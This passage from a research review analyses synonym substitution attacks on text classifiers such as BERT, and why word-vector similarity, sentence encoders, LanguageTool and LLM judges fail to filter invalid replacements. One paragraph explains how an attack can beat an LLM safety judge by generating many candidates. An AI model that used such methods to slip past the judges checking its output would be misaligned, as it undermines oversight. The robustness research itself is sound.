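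Readers who suspected a text could often identify the replaced words. They found 45% of them without knowing how many there were, and 52% in a task that gave them the number. Readers were much more likely to suspect texts whose meaning they found unclear: they suspected 87% of the attacked texts they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest.

When shown the originals for comparison, readers found new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the attacked texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that, among texts shown alone, those with grammatical errors aroused less suspicion than those without. The coding appears to be mixed up. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors, but they seem to have counted "yes" as an error. With the answers reversed, readers suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those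 they found correct, as one would expect.

The figures for individual attacks support this reading. CLARE supposedly has the most errors when its texts appear alone but the fewest new errors when they appear beside the originals. The reverse is true for BERT-Attack.

### Readers compared with WordNet

Readers accept far more of TextFooler's replacements than WordNet lists as synonyms. Hauser and colleagues' workers rated 24% of them above "somewhat agree" in context, whereas Chiang and Lee found that 0.8% were WordNet synonyms for the right sense of the word. The results for PWWS are similar on both measures, with 13% rated above "somewhat agree" and between 16% and 20% matching WordNet.

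A possible cause is that PWWS uses only WordNet synonyms, whereas TextFooler's word vectors also supply near-synonyms that WordNet misses. Even if readers accepted every WordNet synonym and every other form of the original word, these would make up only about 9% of TextFooler's replacements. The remaining 15 percentage points of accepted replacements would have to come from the "other" type, which means readers would accept roughly one in six of those words.

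That figure is rough because it combines two samples. Chiang and Lee's 0.8% comes from news items, while Hauser and colleagues collected 100 pairs for this rating and attacked Yelp reviews as well as news. The change of dataset probably matters little, since "other" words dominate TextFooler's replacements in reviews too. The small sample matters more. At the lower end of its confidence interval, readers accept only 17%, and the share of acceptable "other" words falls to about one in eleven.

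The raters' standard is also looser. They could choose "somewhat agree" for words that lose part of the meaning, and only 12% of TextFooler's replacements scored above "agree". Raters saw just a short fragment, so they could have missed a conflict with the rest of the text. The question did not mention grammar, so they may have accepted some words in the wrong grammatical form.

### Language models as judges

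Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models to judge validity. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) presents an attack that uses language models to improve its replacements, and compares it with older attacks using ratings from both humans and GPT-4. Both rated the new attack much higher. This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only which attack is better overall. Correcting an attack's success rate for invalid replacements requires accurate judgments of individual texts, including borderline ones on which people disagree.

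*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines language models that judge whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful output. It cites earlier findings that strong models agree well with people about general quality, but that judges of harmful output rely more on style than on whether the content would be harmful. A language model judging synonym swaps could make a similar mistake by rewarding fluent sentences, which would favour BERT's replacements.

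*A Coin Flip for Safety* also warns that an attack can accumulate a judge's errors by generating many candidates. The same risk would arise if a synonym substitution attack used a language model as a filter. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid replacements, its errors are independent, and the attack tries 50 invalid candidates for a word, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a random sample could therefore still accept an invalid replacement for almost every word.

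## Why do similarity thresholds and grammar checkers miss invalid words?

TextFooler and BAE test every replacement before accepting it, but readers still reject most of the results. The filters measure how similar two words or texts are, or check for known grammatical errors, and an invalid word can pass both kinds of test. Chiang and Lee tested the three main filters separately on news items from AG-News.

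### Word-vector similarity

A threshold on word-vector similarity works only if valid replacements score higher than invalid ones. To test whether they do, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced and compared each one with its synonyms, antonyms and other forms, and with random words, some frequent in AG-News and some rare. They measured how well a threshold on counter-fitted similarity separates matched-sense synonyms, the only type they regard as valid, from each of the other types.

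Any threshold trades off two quantities:

precision = valid words accepted / all words accepted

recall = valid words accepted / all valid words

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more invalid words get through. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the filter's performance. The area is 1 if every valid word scores higher than every invalid one.

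| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Morphological replacements | 0.433 |

A similarity threshold removes antonyms and random words well, but both are rare among the nearest neighbours that TextFooler uses as candidates. "Toys" is a candidate to replace "Sets" because their vectors are close, which makes it much harder to filter out than a random word. Chiang and Lee did not test these "other" neighbours separately, although they make up 91% of TextFooler's replacements.

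*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a large collection of Turkish synonyms, cites evidence that parallel terms such as "cat" and "dog" can score as high on similarity as synonyms. According to the studies it reviews, this happens not only with older word vectors but also with vectors from transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

### Is 0.433 worse than chance?

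Chiang and Lee say that a random detector would have an area of 0.5. They conclude from the 0.433 that other forms of a word are closer to it than its matched-sense synonyms are. But as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains, the chance level depends on the sizes of the two groups:

chance level = valid words / (valid words + invalid words)

The chance level is 0.5 only if the groups are the same size. "Recommend" has one matched-sense synonym, "commend", and four main other forms. If every word had these counts, the chance level would be 1/5, and an area of 0.433 would mean that synonyms tend to score higher than other forms. For mismatched-sense synonyms, of which "recommend" has two, the chance level would be 1/3. Chiang and Lee do not give the group sizes, so their conclusion about other forms holds only if they balanced the groups.

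The words that attacks use give some independent support. TFAdjusted takes its candidates from the same vectors as TextFooler but raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. Chiang and Lee counted the replacements that each attack made against BERT on AG-News:

| Type | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 3.3% | 9.6% |
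| Morphological | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Other | 90.9% | 42.9% |
| Words replaced | 49,510 | 1,227 |

The stricter filters remove many "other" words, but morphological replacements account for most of the gain. TextFooler used about six of these for every matched-sense synonym, and TFAdjusted used ten. This would be expected if other forms of a word score higher than its synonyms. Suppose "recommends" has a similarity of 0.92 to "recommend" and "commend" has 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 accepts both, while 0.9 accepts only "recommends", which is ungrammatical in "I highly recommend it". However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word threshold, because TFAdjusted also has a stricter sentence filter and a grammar checker, and its ratio is based on only 53 matched-sense synonyms.

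### Sentence encoders

Sentence encoders often give high similarity scores to texts with opposite meanings, although their input includes the surrounding words and they could in principle catch errors that word vectors miss. Herel and colleagues report that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, which is above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. Replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.89, so any threshold that rejects "bad" also rejects "tasty".

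*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side. When the second changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", the prediction correctly changes from "follows" to "contradicts". The USE similarity between the two versions is still 0.93. An attack with a threshold below 0.93 would count the classifier's correct answer as a mistake because the filter failed to reject the replacement.

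Chiang and Lee tested USE more systematically:

1. Take a news item and the positions where TextFooler replaced words, and put those positions in random order.
2. Choose one type of replacement, such as antonyms, and swap in a random word of that type at the first position.
3. Compute the USE similarity between the original and altered texts, using a window of 15 words centred on the latest swap.
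4. Continue to the next position, up to ten swaps.

The sentence similarity tests covered matched-sense synonyms, mismatched-sense synonyms, antonyms, morphological replacements, and random frequent and rare words. Similarity fell as more words were swapped, but it stayed roughly above 0.80 even with random frequent words. Matched-sense and mismatched-sense synonyms scored equally high, and antonyms scored about as high. Morphological replacements scored highest, so a strict sentence filter favours them, as a strict word filter seems to.

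Chiang and Lee compare the similarity score of 0.80 with thresholds of "around 0.85 or even lower", but some attacks use higher thresholds. TextFooler's filter would reject a score of 0.80, as would the stricter filters in BAE and TFAdjusted. The overlap in scores between valid and invalid replacement types is stronger evidence against the filter. After one replacement and after eight, their scores covered largely the same range, so no threshold could separate them.

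### Why word overlap raises the score

A single swap leaves most of a text's words unchanged, so the encoder's vector changes little. A simplified encoder shows the effect. Suppose that it adds up the vectors of *n* words, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the attack replaces one word with another whose cosine similarity to it is *c*, and the new word is also at right angles to the rest, then

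sentence similarity = (*n* − 1 + *c*) / *n*

In a window of 15 words, one unrelated replacement (*c* = 0) gives a similarity of 14/15, or 0.933. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 would therefore accept any single swap, even for an unrelated word. TFAdjusted's threshold of 0.98 would require *c* to be at least 0.7.

USE is more complicated than this formula, but it can be even less sensitive to a replaced word. For the five-word sentence about the movie, the formula gives a similarity of 0.80 if the vectors for "good" and "bad" are at right angles, while USE gives 0.90.

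The formula also shows why window size matters, since a bad swap lowers the score less when the encoder processes more words. AG-News items average about 39 words. If the simplified encoder processed a whole item of that length, an unrelated swap would score 0.974, and a *c* of only 0.22 would meet a threshold of 0.98. Chiang and Lee likewise found much higher USE similarities when they encoded the whole text instead of a window.

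A similarity check that covers only a window around the replaced word misses changes elsewhere in the text. TextFooler replaces about nine words in an average AG-News item, and if these were spread evenly, a 15-word window would contain only three or four of them. Morris preferred to encode the whole text because the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) was trained on complete inputs. Some attacks also compare each version with the previous one rather than with the original, which lets small changes add up.

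Studies of other encoders support the overlap explanation. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) tested several types of language model on English and Portuguese sentences that differed only in a noun phrase. Sentences that shared more words tended to have higher similarity.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using BERT's vector for each word in context. He measured how often each method scores a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase. Random scoring would get 0.5, regardless of how many paraphrases and non-paraphrases there are.

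| Sentence pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, where non-paraphrases share most of their words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE separates ordinary questions fairly well but does little better than chance on PAWS. The pairs in PAWS share most of their words, as do an attacked text and its original.

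### Training and better encoders

Herel and colleagues attribute the weakness with antonyms to how encoders learn. USE learns partly by predicting a text from its surroundings, so it has the same trouble with antonyms as BERT and ordinary word vectors. It also learned from labelled sentence pairs, but this was evidently not enough to separate the two versions of the movie sentence.

Chiang and Lee repeated their swap test with four other encoders. Two of them, versions of DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, were further trained on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people scored for similarity of meaning. On average, both separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did. But DistilBERT, which the A2T attack uses, could not reliably separate synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one.

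The other two encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, ranked among the best in a popular software library, but neither was a suitable filter. By contrast, the library's maintainers had marked the DistilBERT encoder as outdated because of its low quality. An encoder's general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects a single invalid word.

Herel and colleagues built the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) to filter attacks. It averages the vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including film and restaurant reviews. Because "good" and "bad" tend to occur in reviews with opposite labels, training moves their vectors apart. SPE gives the two versions of the movie sentence a similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for the "tasty" version.

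In their human study, they also ran TextFooler with BERTScore and with SPE as the sentence filter. Readers accepted the following shares of the altered texts:

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Tweets, hate speech | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Tweets, offensive language | 27% | 29% | 45% |
| Yelp reviews | 8% | 8% | 42% |

SPE was the best filter on all four datasets, but readers still rejected more than half of its texts on two of them. Some of its advantage on reviews may come from having learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. That would help it reject "bad" as a replacement for "good", but it would be less useful against a swap that changes a fact without changing the tone. It also gave a high score to "tasty", an odd word for a movie, which suggests that it measures approval more than exact meaning.

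Morris was more favourable to USE, concluding that it is an effective filter and that most successful attacks may reveal real errors by the classifier. He attacked the encoders directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. He then compared how often this succeeded with how often synonym swaps fooled a classifier under the same threshold. USE did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and synonym swaps fooled the classifier more than twice as often as antonym swaps fooled USE.

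This conclusion depends on treating all WordNet synonyms as valid. Morris took synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and about three quarters of PWWS's replacements have the wrong sense. Many of the apparent classifier errors could therefore come from invalid swaps. His attack on the encoders used only antonyms, so it did not test whether USE would accept "Toys" for "Sets". He also says human ratings show that attacks preserve meaning about 65% of the time, but that figure is probably TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5 written as a percentage.

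### The grammar checker

TFAdjusted rejects any replacement that causes LanguageTool to report a new error, but Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the texts it produces are still ungrammatical. In one news item, it changed "Vote" to "Voted" in the headline "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Vote", and "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed".

To test the checker, they took 1,039 AG-News texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs by fixed rules:

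- A third-person present form lost its ending, so "misses" became "miss".
- A past-tense form became an "-ing" form, so "won" became "winning".
- Any other form became third-person present, so "hire" became "hires".

The rules changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. Even if each report identified a different wrong verb, LanguageTool would still have missed about 78% of the changed verbs. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers" or, later in the same text, "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount".

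LanguageTool catches some wrong verb forms, such as the "want to knew" that Morris and colleagues list. But a handwritten rule covers only certain patterns, and many English verb forms have more than one use. "Hires" can also be a plural noun, as in "a limit to hires", and "marketed" is correct in "oil marketed abroad". A rule that flagged every such form would often flag correct writing, which may be why LanguageTool doesn't flag them.

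TFAdjusted's filters can therefore miss invalid replacements that are other forms of the original word. These forms tend to score high on word and sentence similarity, and the grammar checker misses many that don't fit the sentence. The part-of-speech filter doesn't catch them all either, because it allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. This probably explains why morphological replacements make up 43% of the words that TFAdjusted used.

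### Why a score can match human judgement and still fail

Hauser and colleagues found that replacements with higher word-vector or USE similarity were much more likely to receive an average human rating of at least 5 out of 7. They pooled the 400 replacements that workers had rated in context and grouped them by score in steps of 0.05. They take the result as support for both scores, but warn that they examined each one separately even though the two are related.

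The result is compatible with Chiang and Lee's. The pool included many unrelated words from the BERT-based attacks, and word-vector similarity is good at separating those from synonyms. Workers also judged only whether the meaning stayed the same, so they could approve "recommends" for "recommend". Chiang and Lee count such a replacement as invalid, so by their standard a filter fails when it accepts the word for its high similarity score.

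A score can also rise with validity at every level without offering a good threshold. The following numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 candidates, 130 are valid, and the valid share rises steadily with similarity:

| Similarity | Candidates | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 15 | 75% |

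At a similarity threshold of 0.5, the filter accepts all 130 valid words, but 87% of the words it accepts are invalid. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the invalid share to 44%, but the filter then rejects about two thirds of the valid words. At 0.9, the invalid share falls to 25%, but the filter rejects 115 of the 130 valid words.

Hauser and colleagues make a similar objection to TFAdjusted. Morris and colleagues set its thresholds at the similarity scores where people agree on average that the meaning stays the same. This discards all the replacements that workers approved at lower scores.

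An attack searches the words that pass the similarity threshold for one that changes the classifier's prediction, rather than picking at random. Hauser and colleagues observe that all four attacks tend to choose words with low similarity to the original. The words an attack uses can therefore be worse than the average word above the threshold.

### Newer encoders and language models

Newer encoders do not clearly solve the problem. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared older encoders with large language models such as LLaMA2 and OLMo on sentences altered by a synonym, an antonym or a negation. The vectors often changed less than expected. The paper tentatively attributes this to high word overlap. Sentence vectors from SBERT, a 2019 encoder, reflected antonyms and negations best.

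*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test encoders for this weakness. A program converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element, for example by inserting an antonym, and turns the graph back into text. The altered sentence shares most of its words with the original but means something else. A good encoder should place the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence, even if the paraphrase shares fewer words with it. Two annotators confirmed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of the pairs they checked. *ALEE* (2026) extends this approach to other languages.

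Some researchers have replaced similarity scores with a language model's judgement. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does so in an attack on text classifiers, arguing that BERTScore could miss the change in meaning when an adjective is swapped for its antonym. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a language model and two people judged whether 150 altered texts kept their meaning. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. The model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show how it would perform if an attack searched for its mistakes.

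Word overlap could mislead these judges too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording texts, uses a language model to check meaning but also measures how many characters have changed. Measuring character changes guards against a judge that approves texts just because they are nearly identical. It would be little help against synonym substitution attacks, which leave most of the text unchanged even when a swap reverses its meaning.

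A language model could also replace LanguageTool, but the evidence on how well models judge grammar is mixed. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models judged grammar inaccurately and tended to answer "yes". When other researchers retested the same sentences in 2024 with instructions closer to those given to people, the models matched the intended answers better than people did.

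## How far does attack success fall when candidates are filtered more strictly?

Stricter filters cut the success of synonym substitution attacks far below the published rates. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until readers agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. Its success rate against BERT then fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Hauser and colleagues found large drops with milder changes, including one that left every threshold unchanged.

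### How human ratings set TFAdjusted's thresholds

TFAdjusted uses the same search and the same word vectors as TextFooler, but different filters. Morris and colleagues set them as follows:

1. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They averaged the ratings of pairs with about the same cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and chose 0.9 as the minimum.
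2. With that minimum in place, they ran the attack at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98 the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same, so this became the sentence threshold.
3. They added the grammar checker LanguageTool and rejected any replacement that caused it to report a new error.

TFAdjusted's 0.98 threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because the two attacks use different sentence encoders. TextFooler uses USE, while Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT trained further on labelled sentence pairs for TFAdjusted. However, Chiang and Lee list USE for both attacks.

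The attacks targeted BERT on three sets of reviews and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and 4 means "agree".

| Dataset | TextFooler's success | TFAdjusted's success | TextFooler's rating | TFAdjusted's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
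| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

TextFooler's three success rates on reviews match those implied by the accuracies Jin and colleagues published for their own program. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on film-review sentences through the TextAttack toolkit, it succeeded 91.1% of the time, so the like-for-like drop on that dataset is about 80 points instead of 76. A larger run on 9,595 training sentences gave similar results. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful texts (77%), and TFAdjusted produced 825 (9%).

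The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers told real film-review sentences from TFAdjusted's in 58.8% of cases, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's.

Morris and colleagues also report that none of TFAdjusted's texts contain new grammatical errors. This is true by design, since the attack discards every text in which LanguageTool finds one. However, LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms and has trouble parsing the film-review sentences, which are in lower case with the punctuation separated from the words.

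Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attack attempts, of which TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. In its one success, TFAdjusted replaced "bits" with "traits" in the phrase "some clever bits", where TextFooler had used "smithereens". BERT had given the correct category a probability of only 60.8% before the attack, so a slight change was enough.

### Which of the three filters matters most?

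Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's filters one at a time and measured success again:

| Filters in use | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

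Removing the word filter restores more than half of the lost attack success on every dataset. On IMDB, the attack then succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler. This is possible because TextFooler requires a word similarity of at least 0.5, while the version without the filter has no minimum.

The grammar check lowers attack success by less than two points on every dataset. This is consistent with LanguageTool missing many errors, but the experiment does not measure the check's effect on its own, because the two similarity filters had already removed most candidates.

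### Why do so few of BERT's candidates survive?

The word filter has an even larger effect on attacks that take their candidates from other sources. Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5, the value TextFooler already uses, to three other attacks. They attacked BERT on 1,000 test texts per dataset and limited the Yelp reviews to those with fewer than 80 words.

| Attack | AG-News, usual filters | AG-News, with the minimum | Yelp, usual filters | Yelp, with the minimum |
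|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

BAE's 0.32% amounts to about three news items. Few words now qualify as replacements because, as Hauser and colleagues explain, each must be among BERT's top predictions, lie close to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors and keep the USE score above 0.936.

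The candidate lists that Chiang and Lee print for the headline about the private space team show how little the sources overlap. These are the words that appear both among the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and among BERT's candidates:

| Original word | Shared with masked prediction | Shared with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Private | none | own, personal, privately |
| Team | computer, group | group, teams |
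| Sets | none | determines, establishes, set |

The lists suggest why BAE fares so badly. It uses masked prediction, whose candidates include none of the 30 nearest neighbours of "Private" or "Sets". BERT-Attack uses reconstruction, whose candidates include a few in each case, and its sentence threshold of 0.2 rejects hardly anything. The filter might accept a somewhat different set from these neighbours, since it requires a similarity of at least 0.5. Overlap with the neighbours also doesn't guarantee quality, since "computer" is still a candidate for "Team".

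TextFooler remained the most effective attack in this comparison, with a success rate of 84.99% on AG-News. It draws its candidates from the same vectors that the filter uses, so the filter rejects far fewer of them than it does for the other attacks.

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, yet its attack success on AG-News still fell by three quarters, so many WordNet synonyms must score below 0.5. Most of the words PWWS uses are synonyms for the wrong sense, so much of this drop comes from removing invalid replacements, but the filter probably removes some good synonyms too.

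### The text used for comparison

A sentence filter can compare each new version of a text with the original or with the version before the latest swap. If it uses the previous version, it measures only the effect of the latest swap, so the meaning can drift over several swaps. For example, after TextFooler changes "Federal Mogul" to "Canada Mogul", the filter compares the next version with a text that already contains "Canada", so that error no longer lowers the score.

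Papers disagree about whether TextFooler compares each candidate text with the original or with the current altered version. Jin and colleagues define a successful attack by its similarity to the original, and describe the filter the same way in their prose. But the pseudocode in the same paper compares each candidate with the current altered version, and uses the original only to choose among candidates that already change the prediction. TextAttack's reimplementation also switches off the comparison with the original. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original, which contradicts both the pseudocode and the reimplementation.

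The choice matters because small changes add up. Suppose that each swap gives a USE similarity of 0.95 to the previous version and that the swaps turn the sentence vector in unrelated directions. The similarity to the original is then roughly the product of the individual scores:

- after one swap, 0.95
- after two swaps, 0.95² ≈ 0.90
- after three swaps, 0.95³ ≈ 0.86

With a threshold of 0.878, a filter that compares each candidate with the original text would reject the third swap. A filter that compares it with the previous version would accept that swap and every later one that scores 0.95. The threshold allows each swap to turn the vector by 0.5 radians, so in the worst case, where every turn is in the same direction, three swaps could reduce the similarity to the original to cos(1.5), or 0.07.

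Hauser and colleagues measured the effect by running TextFooler both ways. They also removed the sentence filter altogether, and then tried higher thresholds while always comparing with the original:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG-News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
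| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

TextFooler's published sentence filter compares each candidate with the previous version of the text, and lowers attack success by only about four points on AG-News and one on Yelp. Comparing candidates with the original text instead, at the same nominal threshold, lowers success by a further 60 points on AG-News and 41 on Yelp. The effect is probably smaller on Yelp because attacks there replace fewer words, 16% on average compared with 24% on AG-News. When an attack replaces only one word, the two comparisons are the same because the previous version is the original.

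The original paper already showed signs of this weakness. Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler without its sentence filter, and the resulting accuracies imply that attack success rose from 86.6% to 92.8% on film-review sentences, from 85.0% to 87.7% on IMDB and from 95.5% to 96.0% on SNLI. They still concluded that the filter removes irrelevant words effectively, citing examples such as "place", which became "spot" with the filter and "mise" without it.

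The tiny change on SNLI probably also has another cause. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check when a text is shorter than the 15-word window, and the attacked SNLI sentences average eight words, so for most of them there was no working sentence filter to remove.

BAE inherited both features. In an email quoted in TextAttack's code for BAE, a BAE author writes that the attack kept most of TextFooler's specifications, including the comparison with the text just before each replacement. The author suggests comparing with the original text instead, and TextAttack's version does this. Hauser and colleagues ran their attacks with TextAttack, so part of the gap between TextFooler's 85% and BAE's 14% on AG-News probably arises because the two attacks compare against different texts.

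### How far do higher thresholds lower success?

With the comparison text fixed, moderate increases in the thresholds still greatly reduce attack success. At a word similarity threshold of 0.7, raising the sentence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 roughly halves TextFooler's success on AG-News and cuts it by about 40% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 then removes a third of the remaining successes on AG-News and more than half on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues describe these settings as not particularly strict, and the word thresholds are well below TFAdjusted's 0.9.

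The sentence filter seems much more effective here than in TFAdjusted's ablation, where the attack succeeded on 87% of IMDB reviews with a sentence threshold of 0.98 and no word filter. The different encoders and datasets may be enough to explain the gap. TFAdjusted may also compare each version with the previous one. Morris and colleagues say they compare the original and altered texts, but Jin and colleagues describe their comparison the same way, so the description doesn't settle the question.

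### Fewer candidates or a better search

Shortening the candidate list also makes an attack stricter. Jin and colleagues note that a longer list or a lower word-similarity threshold gives more varied candidates but texts less similar to the originals, so they chose 50 candidates as a compromise. Chiang and Lee observe that attacks seldom use short lists because they lower the success rate. TextFooler's successes fell by about 40% when Formento and colleagues cut its list from 50 candidates to five.

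A short list still includes bad candidates for words without synonyms, such as "Federal" in "Federal Mogul", but a similarity threshold can leave such words with no candidates. At TFAdjusted's minimum similarity of 0.9, the limit of 50 candidates probably seldom matters, because few words would have that many neighbours so close.

A better search barely makes up for strict filters. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search, which settles one word at a time, and the Genetic Attack's search under the same filters, on 1,000 film-review sentences:

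| Filters | Search | Success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic Attack's | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic Attack's | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the search moves success by one to four points, while changing the filters moves it by more than 80. Readers rated the texts from both searches about equally under TFAdjusted's filters, at 4.06 and 4.11. (The same attack has a rating of 4.18 elsewhere in the paper.)

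These results overturn an earlier comparison in which Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the Genetic Attack by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI and 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB, against older neural networks. The two attacks used different filters, with a minimum word similarity of 0.75 for the Genetic Attack and 0.5 in TextFooler's program. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's advantage came from its looser filters and recommend that researchers test new search methods and new filters separately.

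### What do the strict filters let through?

The texts that still succeed are not all valid, because many of TFAdjusted's replacements are other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee's counts of the words replaced in successful attacks on BERT, from the same AG-News test items, show how unevenly the stricter filters reduced each type:

| Type | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
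| Matched-sense synonyms | 399 | 53 | 87% |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 1,632 | 118 | 93% |
| Morphological | 2,471 | 530 | 79% |
| Other | 45,008 | 526 | 99% |

All four counts fall, partly because far fewer attacks succeed. Morphological replacements fall least and end up at 43.2% of the total, compared with 4.3% for matched-sense synonyms. The morphological share is similar for the other victim models Chiang and Lee examined, at 42.0% for a CNN, 38.9% for an LSTM and 41.5% for RoBERTa.

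Chiang and Lee, who count these replacements as invalid, argue that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier. By their standard, the 5% to 15% success rates are still too high. The high reader ratings don't contradict this, because readers were asked about meaning, not grammar.

Some of these replacements do reveal a real mistake by the classifier. In one film review, TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The plural slightly alters the meaning, but the sentence is grammatical, and any reader would still take it as advice not to see something rather than as praise.

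### Does low success mean that the classifier is robust?

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks when replacements must preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Both conclusions are about the base version of BERT and do not show how larger models would behave.

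A failed attack shows only that the classifier kept its prediction on the altered versions the attack submitted, and strict filters leave few to submit. On film-review sentences, which average 20 words, TFAdjusted used 27 queries per sentence. Ranking the words takes one query per word, which leaves about seven queries for altered versions. Under TextFooler's filters, the same search submitted about 57 altered versions per sentence.

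A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the classifier errs on each version independently with probability *q*, an attack that tries *n* versions succeeds with probability

P(success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With seven versions, TFAdjusted's success rate of 10.6% implies that *q*, the error rate per version, is about 1.6%. At that rate, an attack that could try 57 versions would succeed about 60% of the time. The versions are not really independent, since they share most of their words and later ones build on earlier swaps. Still, the success rate depends on how many versions the filters allow as well as how often the classifier makes mistakes.

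Under TFAdjusted's filters, the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as the greedy search but raised attack success by only 1.4 points. BERT therefore seems to withstand nearly everything these filters allow, including combinations of swaps that the greedy search never tries. Neither search tested how BERT responds to valid replacements that the filters reject.

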